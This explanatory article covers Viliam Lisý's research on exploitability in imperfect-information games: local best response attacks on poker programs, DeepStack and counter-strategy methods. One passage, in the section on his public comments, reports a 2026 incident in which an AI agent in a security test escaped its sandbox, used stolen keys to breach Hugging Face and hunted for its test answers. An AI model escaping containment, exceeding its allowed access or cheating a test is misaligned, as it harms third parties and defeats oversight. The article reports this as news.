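# Viliam Lisý's exploitability research and the adversarial robustness of AI agents

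## What exploitability measures, and Lisý's work and public comments

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against the strongest possible reply than perfect play would guarantee. Researchers use the measure mostly for programs that play two-player games with hidden information, above all poker. In such games, a program can do well against every opponent it has met and still have a weakness that a well-prepared opponent could exploit to win consistently.

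Viliam Lisý, a computer scientist who leads the game theory group at the AI Center of the Czech Technical University in Prague, has spent much of his career on these games. He and Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta devised a method of attacking poker programs that reveals part of their exploitability. With colleagues in Prague, he has also worked on computing strategies that profit from a particular opponent's mistakes. This work concerns how a system fares against someone trying to beat it specifically, rather than against typical opponents. People who deploy AI agents now face the same question, because attackers can study those agents and adapt to them.

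### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a *strategy* gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. In poker, a situation includes only what the player can see: her own cards, the bets so far and any cards on the table. Before the first table cards appear in Texas hold'em, her opponent could hold any of 1,225 two-card hands. She cannot tell these cases apart, so her strategy has to give the same probabilities in all of them.

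A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player wins, the other loses. Two-player poker is zero-sum as long as the house takes no cut.

Now fix one player's strategy and let the opponent know it. The opponent's *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing alone. Two-player zero-sum games have a further property: all their equilibria give the same expected payoff, which game theorists call the value of the game, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least this value whatever the opponent does. The reasoning is short. Against an equilibrium strategy, the opponent's best response earns the opponent's equilibrium payoff and any other reply earns the same or less. Since the payoffs sum to zero, whatever the opponent fails to earn goes to the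 player. (With three players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, this breaks down, because a reply that is bad for the opponent may be bad for the player too.)

Exploitability is the shortfall from that guarantee. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, define it as the expected payoff that a fully rational opponent can achieve above the value of the game. In symbols,

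$$\mathcal{E}(\sigma) = u_{\text{opp}}(\sigma, BR(\sigma)) - u_{\text{opp}}(\sigma^{NE})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strategy under test, $BR(\sigma)$ is the opponent's best response to it, $\sigma^{NE}$ is an equilibrium pair, and $u_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent's expected payoff. The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\sigma$ is an equilibrium strategy.

The subtraction matters when the rules favour one side. Milec and colleagues use a lopsided version of matching pennies as an example, in which one player hides a coin as heads or tails and the other guesses. A correct guess of heads wins 2, a correct guess of tails wins 1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The hider's best plan is to choose heads a third of the time, but the guesser still wins an average of 2/3 per game. This is the value of the game, the least a hider can expect to lose to a guesser who plays optimally.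 A hider who chooses heads half the time loses an average of 1 per game to a guesser who always says heads. Her exploitability is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, the part of the loss she could have avoided.

### A lopsided rock-paper-scissors program

In rock-paper-scissors, where the winner takes one point from the loser, the game's value is zero and the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. A program might instead play rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

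| Opponent | Program's average score | Equilibrium player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.25 | 0 |

The opponent who always plays paper wins the half of the games in which the program plays rock, loses the quarter in which it plays scissors, and draws the rest. No other strategy does better, so the program's exploitability is 0.25 points per game, and it would lose 250 points on average over a thousand games against this opponent.

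Suppose a tester had only the first three opponents. The program would average about 0.08 points per game and the equilibrium player would average 0, so the tester would prefer the exploitable program. The three results are correct, but they only measure performance against those opponents and leave out the fourth.

Testing against a very strong opponent does not fix this. The uniformly random player in the first row is the equilibrium player, and every strategy in this game scores 0 against it. In poker, some mistakes cost money against anybody, but according to Milec and colleagues, even very weak opponents can tie with programs that approximate equilibrium play, or lose to them only very slowly. Local best response, Lisý and Bowling's attack on poker programs, can exploit these weak opponents.

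An agent can expose a serious weakness in a strong program without being good at the game. The attacker in the last row always plays paper, so anyone who notices can win every game with scissors. Milec and colleagues make the same point about best responses in general, which they consider useful for judging a strategy but brittle in actual play, where the opponent may differ from the one the attacker prepared for.

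One can object that exploitability is too pessimistic, because it assumes an opponent who knows the strategy completely and replies perfectly, and a program may go for years without meeting one. Low exploitability also does not ensure high winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every game. Milec and colleagues call equilibrium play "overly conservative" against weak opponents for this reason. How much weight the worst case deserves depends on the likely opponents. Average performance is a sensible guide against casual players, but not against someone with money at stake and time to study the program.

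### Why rankings measure relative strength

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A relation with such a cycle is called *non-transitive*, and it makes players hard to rank. A rating system such as Elo, which is used in chess, gives each player one number and predicts that the player with the higher number will tend to win, so it can't correctly predict all three results in a cycle.

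A tournament still produces a ranking, but it depends on which programs enter. Suppose ten programs play a round-robin of rock-paper-scissors, where six always play rock, three always play scissors and one always plays paper. A win counts +1 and a loss −1. The paper program beats six opponents and loses to three, so it finishes first with +3. The rock programs get +2 each, and the scissors programs get −5 each. If six had played scissors, three paper and one rock, the rock program would have won.

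When the equilibrium player joins the original field, it breaks even on average against every opponent and finishes eighth of eleven. The seven programs above it all have an exploitability of 1 per game, the worst possible, while its own is zero.

Real games are rarely this cyclic, and in most of them better players tend to beat worse ones. But a first place, or a record of beating every human professional, measures a program only against the opponents it played. Adding more opponents helps reveal how exploitable it is only if one of them comes close to the best response. Ordinary competitors have little reason to do this, because they are trying to do well against the whole field, and a strategy built to beat one entrant may lose to all the others. This is why a Go program could be far stronger than any human and still lose to an agent that researchers had trained solely to beat it.

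### Lower bounds, and what a failed attack is worth

Finding a best response in rock-paper-scissors only requires checking three moves, because some best response always consists of fixed choices rather than a mixture. A large game has too many decision points to list, and Milec and colleagues describe even the best response as non-trivial to compute. Hidden information makes it harder. To interpret a bet, the attacker has to work out how often the program would make it with each set of cards it might hold, and that depends on everything the program did earlier in the hand.

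What a tester can do is build some attacker, let it play, and count its winnings. Since the best response earns at least as much as any other strategy $\tau$,

$$u_{\text{opp}}(\sigma, \tau) - u_{\text{opp}}(\sigma^{NE}) \leq \mathcal{E}(\sigma)$$

The attacker's winnings above the value of the game are therefore a *lower bound on exploitability*, and the true figure may be much larger. For example, an attacker who plays paper half the time and picks at random otherwise earns 0.125 per game against the lopsided program, which is half the program's true exploitability.

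The bound holds for any attacker that plays legally, however crude its method. The attacker may know the program's full strategy, including its source code, because the best response assumes this knowledge anyway. But it may not look at the program's hidden cards during play, because it could then win more than any best response, and its winnings would no longer give a valid bound. In a game of chance, the tester also needs enough hands to separate skill from luck before treating the attacker's winnings as a bound.

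A tester learns much less from a failed attack. An attacker who always plays rock against the lopsided program breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.25 per game. The first result shows only that exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every strategy in every game, and the second gives an even weaker bound. Someone who tried only these two attacks would have found no weakness, even though always playing paper beats the program easily. A failed attack is evidence of strength only when there is a separate reason to think the attack was close to the best available, and such reasons are hard to find in large games.

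The same gap affects comparisons between programs. If one attacker wins 0.2 per game from program A and 0.1 from program B, B is not necessarily safer, because it may have a larger weakness that the attacker did not find.

### Lisý's career

Lisý earned master's degrees in theoretical computer science at Charles University in Prague and in artificial intelligence at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and a doctorate at the Czech Technical University. He then joined Bowling's team at the University of Alberta as a postdoctoral researcher. He co-authored DeepStack, a program for two-player no-limit poker that the team described in *Science* in 2017.

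Lisý's current title is docent, roughly an associate professor, according to his departmental staff page, Czech Technical University's *doc. Mgr. Viliam Lisý, MSc., Ph.D*. His AI Center profile, Czech Technical University's *Viliam Lisý*, lists him as "Assistant Professor". This is probably out of date, because Avast's *Petr Somol*, a set of staff biographies from when Lisý was also a principal scientist at that security company, already lists him as an associate professor.

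Much of his other work concerns computer security. From 2013 to 2015 he led a project, funded by the US Navy's Office of Naval Research Global, on tuning intrusion detection systems against a "rational adversary". His papers from those years cover honeypots (decoy machines that lure intruders), attack graphs (maps of the steps an intruder can chain together), and catching people who smuggle data out of a network.

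A rational adversary in security is a best responder, choosing the attack that works best against the defense in place. Suppose a company raises an alarm whenever an employee uploads more than 100 megabytes in a day. Checked against records of past thefts, the rule may catch nearly all of them. But a thief who knows the rule can upload 99 megabytes a day and never be caught. A detector's score on past attacks, like a tournament result, is an average over particular opponents, so it doesn't measure performance against an opponent who adapts. One remedy that game theory suggests is to vary the threshold at random, as a good rock-paper-scissors player varies her moves. In 2014 Lisý published a paper with Robert Kessl and Tomáš Pevný on choosing a detector's settings at random.

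More recently, Lisý has also become interested in AI agents. Czech Technical University has advertised for a researcher to work under him on agents built from large language models, and the advertisement lists such agents among his research interests, along with game theory, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity.

### Public comments on AI and its risks

Lisý often explains AI on Czech television, and his most direct published remarks on a safety incident date from 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had got out of control during a security test and breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Blesk, *Vzpoura strojů?*, 2026, citing the Czech news agency ČTK). The test was meant to measure how well the models could find software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them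 helping with attacks. The models were supposed to use their one outside connection only to download tools, but they found a way through it to the open internet and used stolen keys to get past Hugging Face's defences, looking for the answers to their test.

Lisý told Czech Television that the case was unusual because the model "wasn't tasked with escaping the confined space", according to Czech Technical University's *AI Models on the Run*. He said it escaped anyway and hacked a company to complete its original task. He added that researchers commonly test unpredictable software in an isolated environment, where they have more control over it, and that such software attacks much as a human would, but significantly faster.

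In these remarks the AI system is the attacker, whereas exploitability is about a system under attack. One could connect the two, though Lisý did not, by treating the test environment as the fixed strategy and the escape as a successful reply that the environment's designers had not foreseen.

The available descriptions of his other appearances contain less about risk. On Czech Television, he discussed the AI Action Summit in Paris and the difficulties of regulating AI in Europe, but Czech Technical University's list of media appearances gives only the topics, not his views. The tabloid Blesk gave him three printed pages. Czech Technical University's *Viliam Lisý in Blesk* describes the subjects as AI research, its resemblance to the human brain and the opportunities ahead, and does not mention danger. No known public statement by Lisý links exploitability to AI safety. That link comes mostly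 from other researchers, who have attacked Go programs and language models in much the way that he and Bowling attacked poker programs.

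## The local best response test of poker programs

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a poker game for two players. Each gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up: three after the first round of betting and one after each of the next two. A fourth round follows. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the other player's bet, or raise by any number of chips she has left. A call with no bet to match is a check.

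When the rules fix the size of every bet, poker has just under 10^14 decision points, and researchers can compute a best response to a program exactly. If players can choose their bet sizes, the number exceeds 10^160, which is too many to compute an exact best response. Researchers therefore compared no-limit programs only by having them play each other, mainly in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ended in 2018. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), a way to get a lower bound on a program's exploitability with little computation.

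Researchers report poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and the small blind is half of it. The two players alternate between the blinds, so someone who folds every hand loses 750 mBB/h on average. A professional aims to win at least 50 mBB/h.

### How programs shrink the game

The designers of the strongest competition programs solved a smaller version of the game, called an *abstraction*, instead of the full game. Card abstraction groups hands with similar strength and potential to improve, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. Betting abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or all remaining chips (all-in). Together they cut the game to about 10^14 situations (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*). An algorithm can then come close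 to an equilibrium of the smaller game by repeatedly playing a strategy against itself and correcting its mistakes.

During play, the program has to match the real situation to one in the small game. If the opponent makes a bet that the abstraction leaves out, the program rounds it to a nearby size, which is called *translation*. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, describe this step as potentially highly exploitable. Suppose the pot is 100 chips in the last round and the opponent bets 150. A caller pays 150 for a chance at 250, so she needs to win 37.5% of the time to break even. A program that treats the bet as 100 will call with hands that win only 34% of the time, and lose money.

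### How LBR chooses an action

LBR plays ordinary hands of poker against the program. It has access to the program's full strategy but cannot see its cards.

At the start of a hand, LBR gives equal probability to each of the 1,225 hands that the program could hold. This distribution is the program's *range*. Each time the program acts, LBR looks up how likely that action was with each hand and updates the range by Bayes' rule:

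$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}$$

Here $\pi(h)$ is the probability that the program holds hand $h$, and $\sigma(s,h,a)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ with that hand in situation $s$. Suppose the program raises 80% of the time with a pair of aces and 10% of the time with a seven and a two. After a raise, the odds of aces against seven-two are eight times what they were. LBR computes the range without approximation because it uses the exact cards and the program's actual strategy.

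When it is LBR's turn, it computes $w$, its probability of winning if both players show their cards at the end. To do this it goes through every way the remaining shared cards could fall and compares its hand with the whole range. It then values each action on the assumption that nobody bets again after it. Folding counts as zero, so chips already in the pot are gone. If the pot holds $P$ chips and LBR must add $c$ to stay in, calling is worth

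$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

A bet may also make the program fold. LBR finds the probability of this, $f$, by adding up the program's folding probabilities over its range. It also works out the range that remains if the program does not fold, and its own probability of winning against that range, $w'$. Raising by $a$ chips is worth

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big]$$

LBR repeats this for every bet size on a fixed list and takes the action with the highest value. If no value is above zero, it folds.

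For example, suppose the pot is 10, checking is free and LBR wins 40% of showdowns. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. A bet of 10 would make the program fold half the time, and LBR would win 30% of showdowns when called, because the program folds its weaker hands. The bet is worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (0.3 \times 20 - 0.7 \times 10) = 4.5$$

So LBR bets. It loses one chip on average when the program calls, but the folds more than make up for that. If the program folded less than about 45% of the time and nothing else changed, checking would be better. LBR can tell which action is better only because it knows the program's strategy.

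LBR's assumption that nobody bets again is usually false, and LBR itself may bet on its next turn. This can reduce LBR's winnings, but the result is still valid because any attacker that plays legally gives a lower bound on exploitability. The players swap positions, so the value of the game is zero and the bound is LBR's average winnings.

Lisý and Bowling first tried local best response (LBR) on a program that always calls. The best response to this program is easy to work out: the attacker waits until all the cards are out, then goes all-in if she is more likely than not to win. She does this on half the hands, winning three-quarters of them and losing a quarter. With 200 big blinds at stake, she wins an average of 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won about 34 when it could bet in every round and 49 when it could bet only in the last two. It won nothing when it could only fold or call.

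### Results against competition programs

Lisý and Bowling then attacked four programs from the competition: the 2013 and 2014 versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. Each test consisted of 50,000 deals, each played from both sides to reduce the effect of luck. In some tests LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes, from a twentieth of the pot to all-in. In tests where it bet only in the last two rounds, it always checked or called in the first two.

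| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |

*LBR's winnings in mBB/h.*

Each of these programs was exploitable for more than 3,180 mBB/h, with 97.5% confidence. Each would have lost less than a quarter as much to its worst-case opponent by folding every hand. Yet the matches among the top three programs of 2016 were all decided by less than 24 mBB/h.

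The 2016 winner, Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8, is missing from the table because its team could not support the test before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, since its designers had simplified the strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

Lisý and Bowling traced most of the losses to card abstraction. When LBR used only bets that were in Hyperborean's own abstraction, the program didn't have to round any bets, but LBR still won 4,743 mBB/h from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version. Allowing all 56 sizes added about 300 against the 2013 version and nothing against the 2014 version. Competition programs had generally come close to solving their small games, which leaves the merging of hands as the main source of error. *Search in Imperfect Information Games (2021)* instead attributes the exploitability that LBR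 uncovered to translation, the rounding of bets. Although this explanation doesn't fit the Hyperborean results, it fits those of a fifth program that Lisý and Bowling tested.

This program, called Full Cards, had no card abstraction. To make that feasible, its designers allowed it only pot-sized and all-in bets and halved the stacks to 100 big blinds. Even so, its strategy filled almost two terabytes and took about 14 years of processor time to compute. LBR lost money when limited to the same bets, but won 2,403 mBB/h when it could use all 56 sizes in the last two rounds. When Full Cards rounded bets at random between neighbouring sizes, instead of always to the same one, LBR still won 1,981 mBB/h. The available storage allowed a designer to represent either the cards or the bets in detail, but not both, and either choice left a large weakness. Lisý and Bowling concluded that getting close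 to equilibrium would take a "substantial paradigm shift".

### Tournament rank and exploitability

Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 competition, but Moravčík and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable. LBR's best result was 4,020 mBB/h against Slumbot and 3,302 against Act1, and Lisý and Bowling describe Act1 as the least exploitable of the competition programs they tested. This is plausible, but both figures are lower bounds on exploitability. LBR won far more from Act1 than from Slumbot when it used 56 bet sizes in every round, so those tests alone would have suggested the opposite order. The evidence that both programs were very exploitable is much stronger than the evidence about which was more exploitable.

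*PokaiTrainer (2026)* adapted LBR to a program for competitive Pokémon battles and found a similar gap. One version of the program broke even against a set of fixed opponents, but the adapted LBR exploited it in every mode of play tested.

Most poker evaluation is still head-to-head. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against a program that approximates equilibrium play. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mBB/h. They point out that models lose to such an opponent through actions that are bad in themselves, but not through "frequency mistakes", where a player chooses reasonable actions too often or too rarely. For instance, before the shared cards came out, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best hands, so an attentive opponent could infer what it held. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable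 for this reason, but their benchmark does not measure exploitability.

### Where LBR falls short

LBR is greedy, so when it can bet early, it tends to make large bets that look good at that moment. These either commit its chips before the program's play has revealed much about its hand or make the program fold while the pot is still small. Against the 2013 Hyperborean, LBR won 5,062 mBB/h when it could bet only in the last two rounds, but 619 mBB/h when it could bet from the start. A true best response could never do worse with more options, because it could ignore the extra ones. LBR can do worse, so the tester has to try several settings and keep the best result.

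LBR also needs the program's complete strategy, because for each bet it considers, it looks up how the program would respond with every possible hand. The creators of Slumbot and Act1 had to write special interfaces to provide this. An opponent at the table has no such access and might take much longer to find the same weakness. The lookups are also slow. With 56 bet sizes, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to eight hours.

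The most serious problem is that LBR can miss a weakness entirely. Full Cards was simple enough for Lisý and Bowling to compute a true best response limited to the pot-sized and all-in bets that the program itself used. This response won 90 mBB/h against Full Cards, while LBR lost 536 mBB/h using the same bets. Looking further ahead would help, and Lisý and his colleagues in Prague later built an attack that does so and outperforms LBR at poker.

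Researchers still use LBR, and its large losses still need careful interpretation. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a program that roughly tied with a later version of Slumbot over 900,000 hands. LBR lost about 1,623 mBB/h to the program, more than twice what it would have lost by folding every hand. LBR could not fold early because the test made it check or call through the first two rounds. A best response never does worse than always folding, so LBR was far from a best response here, and its loss gives little information about how exploitable the program is.

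### LBR against DeepStack

DeepStack, which Lisý co-authored, computes what to do at each decision from the actual cards and bets, rather than using a stored strategy for a smaller game. It looks ahead to a depth limit, where a neural network estimates what each possible hand is worth. Because it recomputes its strategy after every bet, it never has to round the opponent's bet to a size its strategy already covers. Moravčík and colleagues report that it beat a group of 33 professional players by 492 mBB/h over 44,852 hands.

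They also ran LBR against it in four settings, and LBR lost in all of them:

| LBR's options | LBR's result against DeepStack (mBB/h) |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | −428 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | −383 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | −775 |
| 56 bet sizes, second round only | −602 |

The third setting had won at least 3,302 mBB/h from every competition program and 2,403 from Full Cards, so its result against DeepStack is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the weaknesses that abstraction had caused in those programs. The fourth setting targets the second round, where DeepStack relies most on its neural networks, and it did no better.

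These results do not put an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability. LBR had also lost to Full Cards in a setting where a best response would have won. Moravčík and colleagues say that the experiments "do not prove that DeepStack is flawless", only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

They do have a theoretical argument that does not depend on any attack. They proved that the exploitability of DeepStack's method is less than

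$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimates at the depth limit, $T$ is the number of rounds of computation per decision, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. Better estimates and more computation therefore bring the method as close to equilibrium as one likes. But the proof requires the program to consider every legal bet when it looks ahead. To play at human speed, the actual DeepStack considered only a few, so the guarantee does not cover it.

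Zarick and colleagues later built a close copy of DeepStack. LBR, limited to folding and calling, lost 536 mBB/h to it, somewhat more than it had lost to the original. The copy then lost to a later version of Slumbot by 63 mBB/h over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 40, so luck could explain the loss. If the loss was real, Slumbot's winnings are a lower bound on the copy's exploitability, and play against an ordinary competitor revealed a weakness that LBR had missed.

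## Computing counter-strategies with limited look-ahead

LBR looks one action ahead and then assumes that nobody bets again. Milec and colleagues generalised it into an attack called *continual depth-limited best response* (CDBR), which can look several actions ahead and then assumes that both players play rationally. CDBR also works in games without betting. It produces a *counter-strategy*, a strategy computed to profit from one particular opponent's mistakes.

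### How CDBR works

CDBR needs the opponent's complete strategy and a depth limit. It builds the part of the game between the current position and the limit, and fixes the opponent's play there to the known strategy. At the limit it uses a *value function*, usually a neural network, which estimates what each player would earn if both played an equilibrium from then on. CDBR then chooses its own strategy to maximise its winnings in this small game:

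$$\mathcal{B}(\sigma^F) = \arg\max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \sigma^F)_V^T$$

Here $\sigma^F$ is the opponent's fixed strategy, $T$ is the part of the game up to the look-ahead limit, and $V$ is the value function. CDBR keeps the strategy it has found, then solves the next part of the game, repeating this until the game ends.

An exact best response would need a value function trained on the particular opponent, and training takes too long to repeat for each one. CDBR uses the same value function against every opponent, so it can respond to a new strategy in real time, but it doesn't use information about the opponent's play beyond the look-ahead limit.

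The assumption of rational play also guarantees that CDBR, with an exact value function, earns at least the value of the game, because a real opponent can do no better after the limit than a rational one. LBR has no such guarantee. When Milec and colleagues tested both attacks on a series of opponents increasingly close to equilibrium, LBR eventually lost money, while CDBR never did.

### The test on Slumbot

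Milec and colleagues then attacked a newer version of Slumbot in full no-limit hold'em. CDBR and LBR could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all-in. The comparison also included approximate best response (ABR), a neural network that other researchers had trained against the same version of Slumbot.

| Attack | Winnings against Slumbot (mBB/h) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ABR | 1,259 | not reported |
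| LBR | 1,388 | ± 150 |
| CDBR | 1,774 | ± 137 |

Slumbot lost more than twice as much to CDBR as it would have lost by folding every hand. All three figures are lower bounds on the same exploitability, so the highest is the most informative, and a tester using only LBR would have missed almost 400 mBB/h of it. CDBR's lead over ABR is less certain without a confidence interval, although Milec and colleagues consider it significant if ABR's creators played more than 50,000 hands.

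LBR had won 4,020 mBB/h from the 2016 Slumbot when restricted to checking or calling in the first two rounds. Milec and colleagues found that this restriction no longer helped against the newer version. Slumbot may have become harder to exploit, or LBR may now miss more of its weaknesses. We can't tell which from these results, because LBR gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

### How much of the best response CDBR finds

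In a small game, researchers can compute the true best response and check how close an attack comes to it. Two such games are Leduc hold'em, a six-card form of poker in which each player gets one card and both share one face-up card, and Goofspiel, in which players bid for prizes with numbered cards. The opponent in this test chose its actions uniformly at random.

| Game | CDBR, 1 action ahead | CDBR, 3 ahead | CDBR, 5 ahead | ABR | Best equilibrium strategy |
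|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% | 98% | 32.6% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 50.4% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 90.7% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 45.9% |

*Share of the best response's gain, where gain means winnings above the value of the game.*

The last column gives the equilibrium strategy that wins the most against this opponent. A player has to use an exploitable strategy to win more.

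Against some other opponents, CDBR won less when it searched deeper. Milec and colleagues use a variant of matching pennies to explain how this can happen. A player wins 1 for guessing the opponent's coin correctly, but when she correctly guesses tails, the opponent can choose to pay her 10 instead. A rational opponent would never do this, but suppose this one always does, and shows heads two-thirds of the time. The player then wins an average of 10/3 per game by always guessing tails.

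A player whose search stops just before the payment decision assumes a payment of 1. Because the search includes the bias towards heads, the player guesses heads every time and wins only 2/3. With a search too shallow to include even the bias, the player would guess at random, as in equilibrium, and win 2. The deeper search does worse because exploiting the bias, a small mistake, means missing a much larger one.

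### Why counter-strategies are brittle

A counter-strategy is usually exploitable itself, just as always playing paper is in rock-paper-scissors. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured this in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes. They computed an approximate best response to each of seven programs, then played it against the other six and a near-equilibrium program.

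One of their targets, A60, was a failed experiment that played very badly. The response to it won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand against A60, but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other programs. Always folding loses 750 in this unit too. The six responses computed against other programs all lost to A60, while the near-equilibrium program beat it by 93.

Even a small error in the model substantially reduced the winning margin. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, used the same method and the same abstraction, and differed only in how long their creators had run the computation. The response to S1239 beat S1239 by 106, while the response to S1399 beat S1239 by 75.

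### The restricted Nash response

To reduce this risk, Johanson and colleagues proposed the *restricted Nash response*. It is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game that begins with a random draw. With probability $p$ the opponent has to follow the model, and with probability $1-p$ the opponent is free to play whatever hurts the player most. The player doesn't see the draw, so she needs one strategy for both cases. At $p=0$ she plays an equilibrium of the original game, and at $p=1$ a best response to the model.

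The lopsided rock-paper-scissors program, which plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, shows what happens in between:

| $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Gain against the program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy wins two-thirds as much as always playing paper and is a third as exploitable. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise would win the same amount, but its exploitability would be 0.667, twice as high. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy can win more against the model than a restricted Nash response does without being more exploitable.

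In their poker test, they chose $p$ so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 in the abstraction. The new response to A60 won 582 against A60, about a quarter of what the earlier response won, and lost at most 45 to any other program.

There is also a simple limit on the risk. Let $G$ be the response's gain against the model and $E$ its exploitability. In the modified game it earns $pG-(1-p)E$ above the value of the original game. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least zero there, because it can't be exploited and never does worse than the value against the model. The restricted Nash response does at least as well, so $pG-(1-p)E \geq 0$, and therefore

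$$E \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,G$$

The player risks at most a ninth of what she stands to gain at $p=0.1$, an equal amount at $p=0.5$, and nine times as much at $p=0.9$. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the limit at $p=2/3$ is twice the gain, and the middle strategy's exploitability equals this limit.

### Adding a depth limit

Milec and colleagues combined this idea with limited look-ahead. A program that solves a game piece by piece must account for how a worst-case opponent could have played differently earlier on. The usual constructions for this assume that the program's strategy never gets worse from one piece to the next, but a counter-strategy is deliberately somewhat exploitable. In one small example, a move would lose the player 3 against a worst-case opponent. One standard construction estimated the loss at 3.5 and another at 2. Overestimating the loss makes a program too cautious,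 and underestimating it makes the program more exploitable than the chosen $p$ should allow.

Their solution keeps all the earlier parts of the game on the path to the current position and uses the value function for branches off that path. The problem to solve therefore grows with every step, which is manageable in poker but not in a long game such as Stratego.

The limit on exploitability still holds for the depth-limited version, with extra terms for errors in the value function and in the solving. In Leduc hold'em, actual exploitability was usually far below this limit. At $p=0.5$, it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The method could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while staying almost unexploitable. But exploitability could exceed the gain when the opponent was close to equilibrium and the value function was only approximate, because there was little to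 gain and the errors remained.

### Mistakes beyond the depth limit

Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, pointed out that this approach can miss opponent mistakes that occur beyond the depth limit. For example, an opponent might always give up a few moves after hearing "please let me win". If the surrender comes after the depth limit, the search finds no benefit in saying the phrase because it assumes rational play from that point on.

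They demonstrated the problem with a tiny game of Battleships. Each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two board, and the players take turns shooting. The opponent shoots second and picks squares at random, but always leaves the top-left corner until last. A player who hides her ship in that corner always wins, because she can try all four squares before the opponent's fourth shot.

| Opponent moves within the look-ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
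|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDBR | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| New method (ABD) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper labels these figures win rates, but 0.25 is the value of the game when a win counts +1 and a loss −1. It means that the first shooter wins 62.5% of games when both sides play at random.

The opponent's first move is placing its own ship, so a one-move look-ahead contains no shots. A two-move look-ahead includes the first shot, which never hits the corner. But CDBR assumes rational play after that, so it predicts that the second shot will hit a ship that is always in the corner. A randomly placed ship survives until shot 2.5 on average, so CDBR chooses random placement. With a three-move look-ahead, CDBR calculates that the corner is safe until at least the third shot and switches to placing the ship there.

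The new method, *adapting beyond depth-limit* (ABD), replaces the value function with a small *portfolio* of complete strategies for the rest of the game. At the depth limit, each player picks one strategy from their portfolio, and a table gives the payoff for every pair of choices. The modelled opponent's portfolio contains only its known strategy, so the payoffs include its later mistakes. A worst-case opponent can still choose from a full portfolio. In the Battleships test, the portfolio had four strategies, each avoiding a different square and otherwise shooting at random.

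A portfolio with every sensible strategy would give an exact restricted Nash response, but even a five-by-five Battleships board with two small ships would need about 10^25 strategies. When Milec and colleagues used a portfolio of just two strategies in Leduc hold'em, one that only checked or folded and one that only bet or called, ABD could not produce an unexploitable strategy for any value of $p$.

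With $p=1$, they compared it with CDBR against four opponents with extreme habits and 1,000 randomly generated ones:

| Leduc opponent | CDBR | ABD |
|---|---|---|
| Checks or folds in round 1, bets or calls in round 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| The reverse | 5 | 5 |
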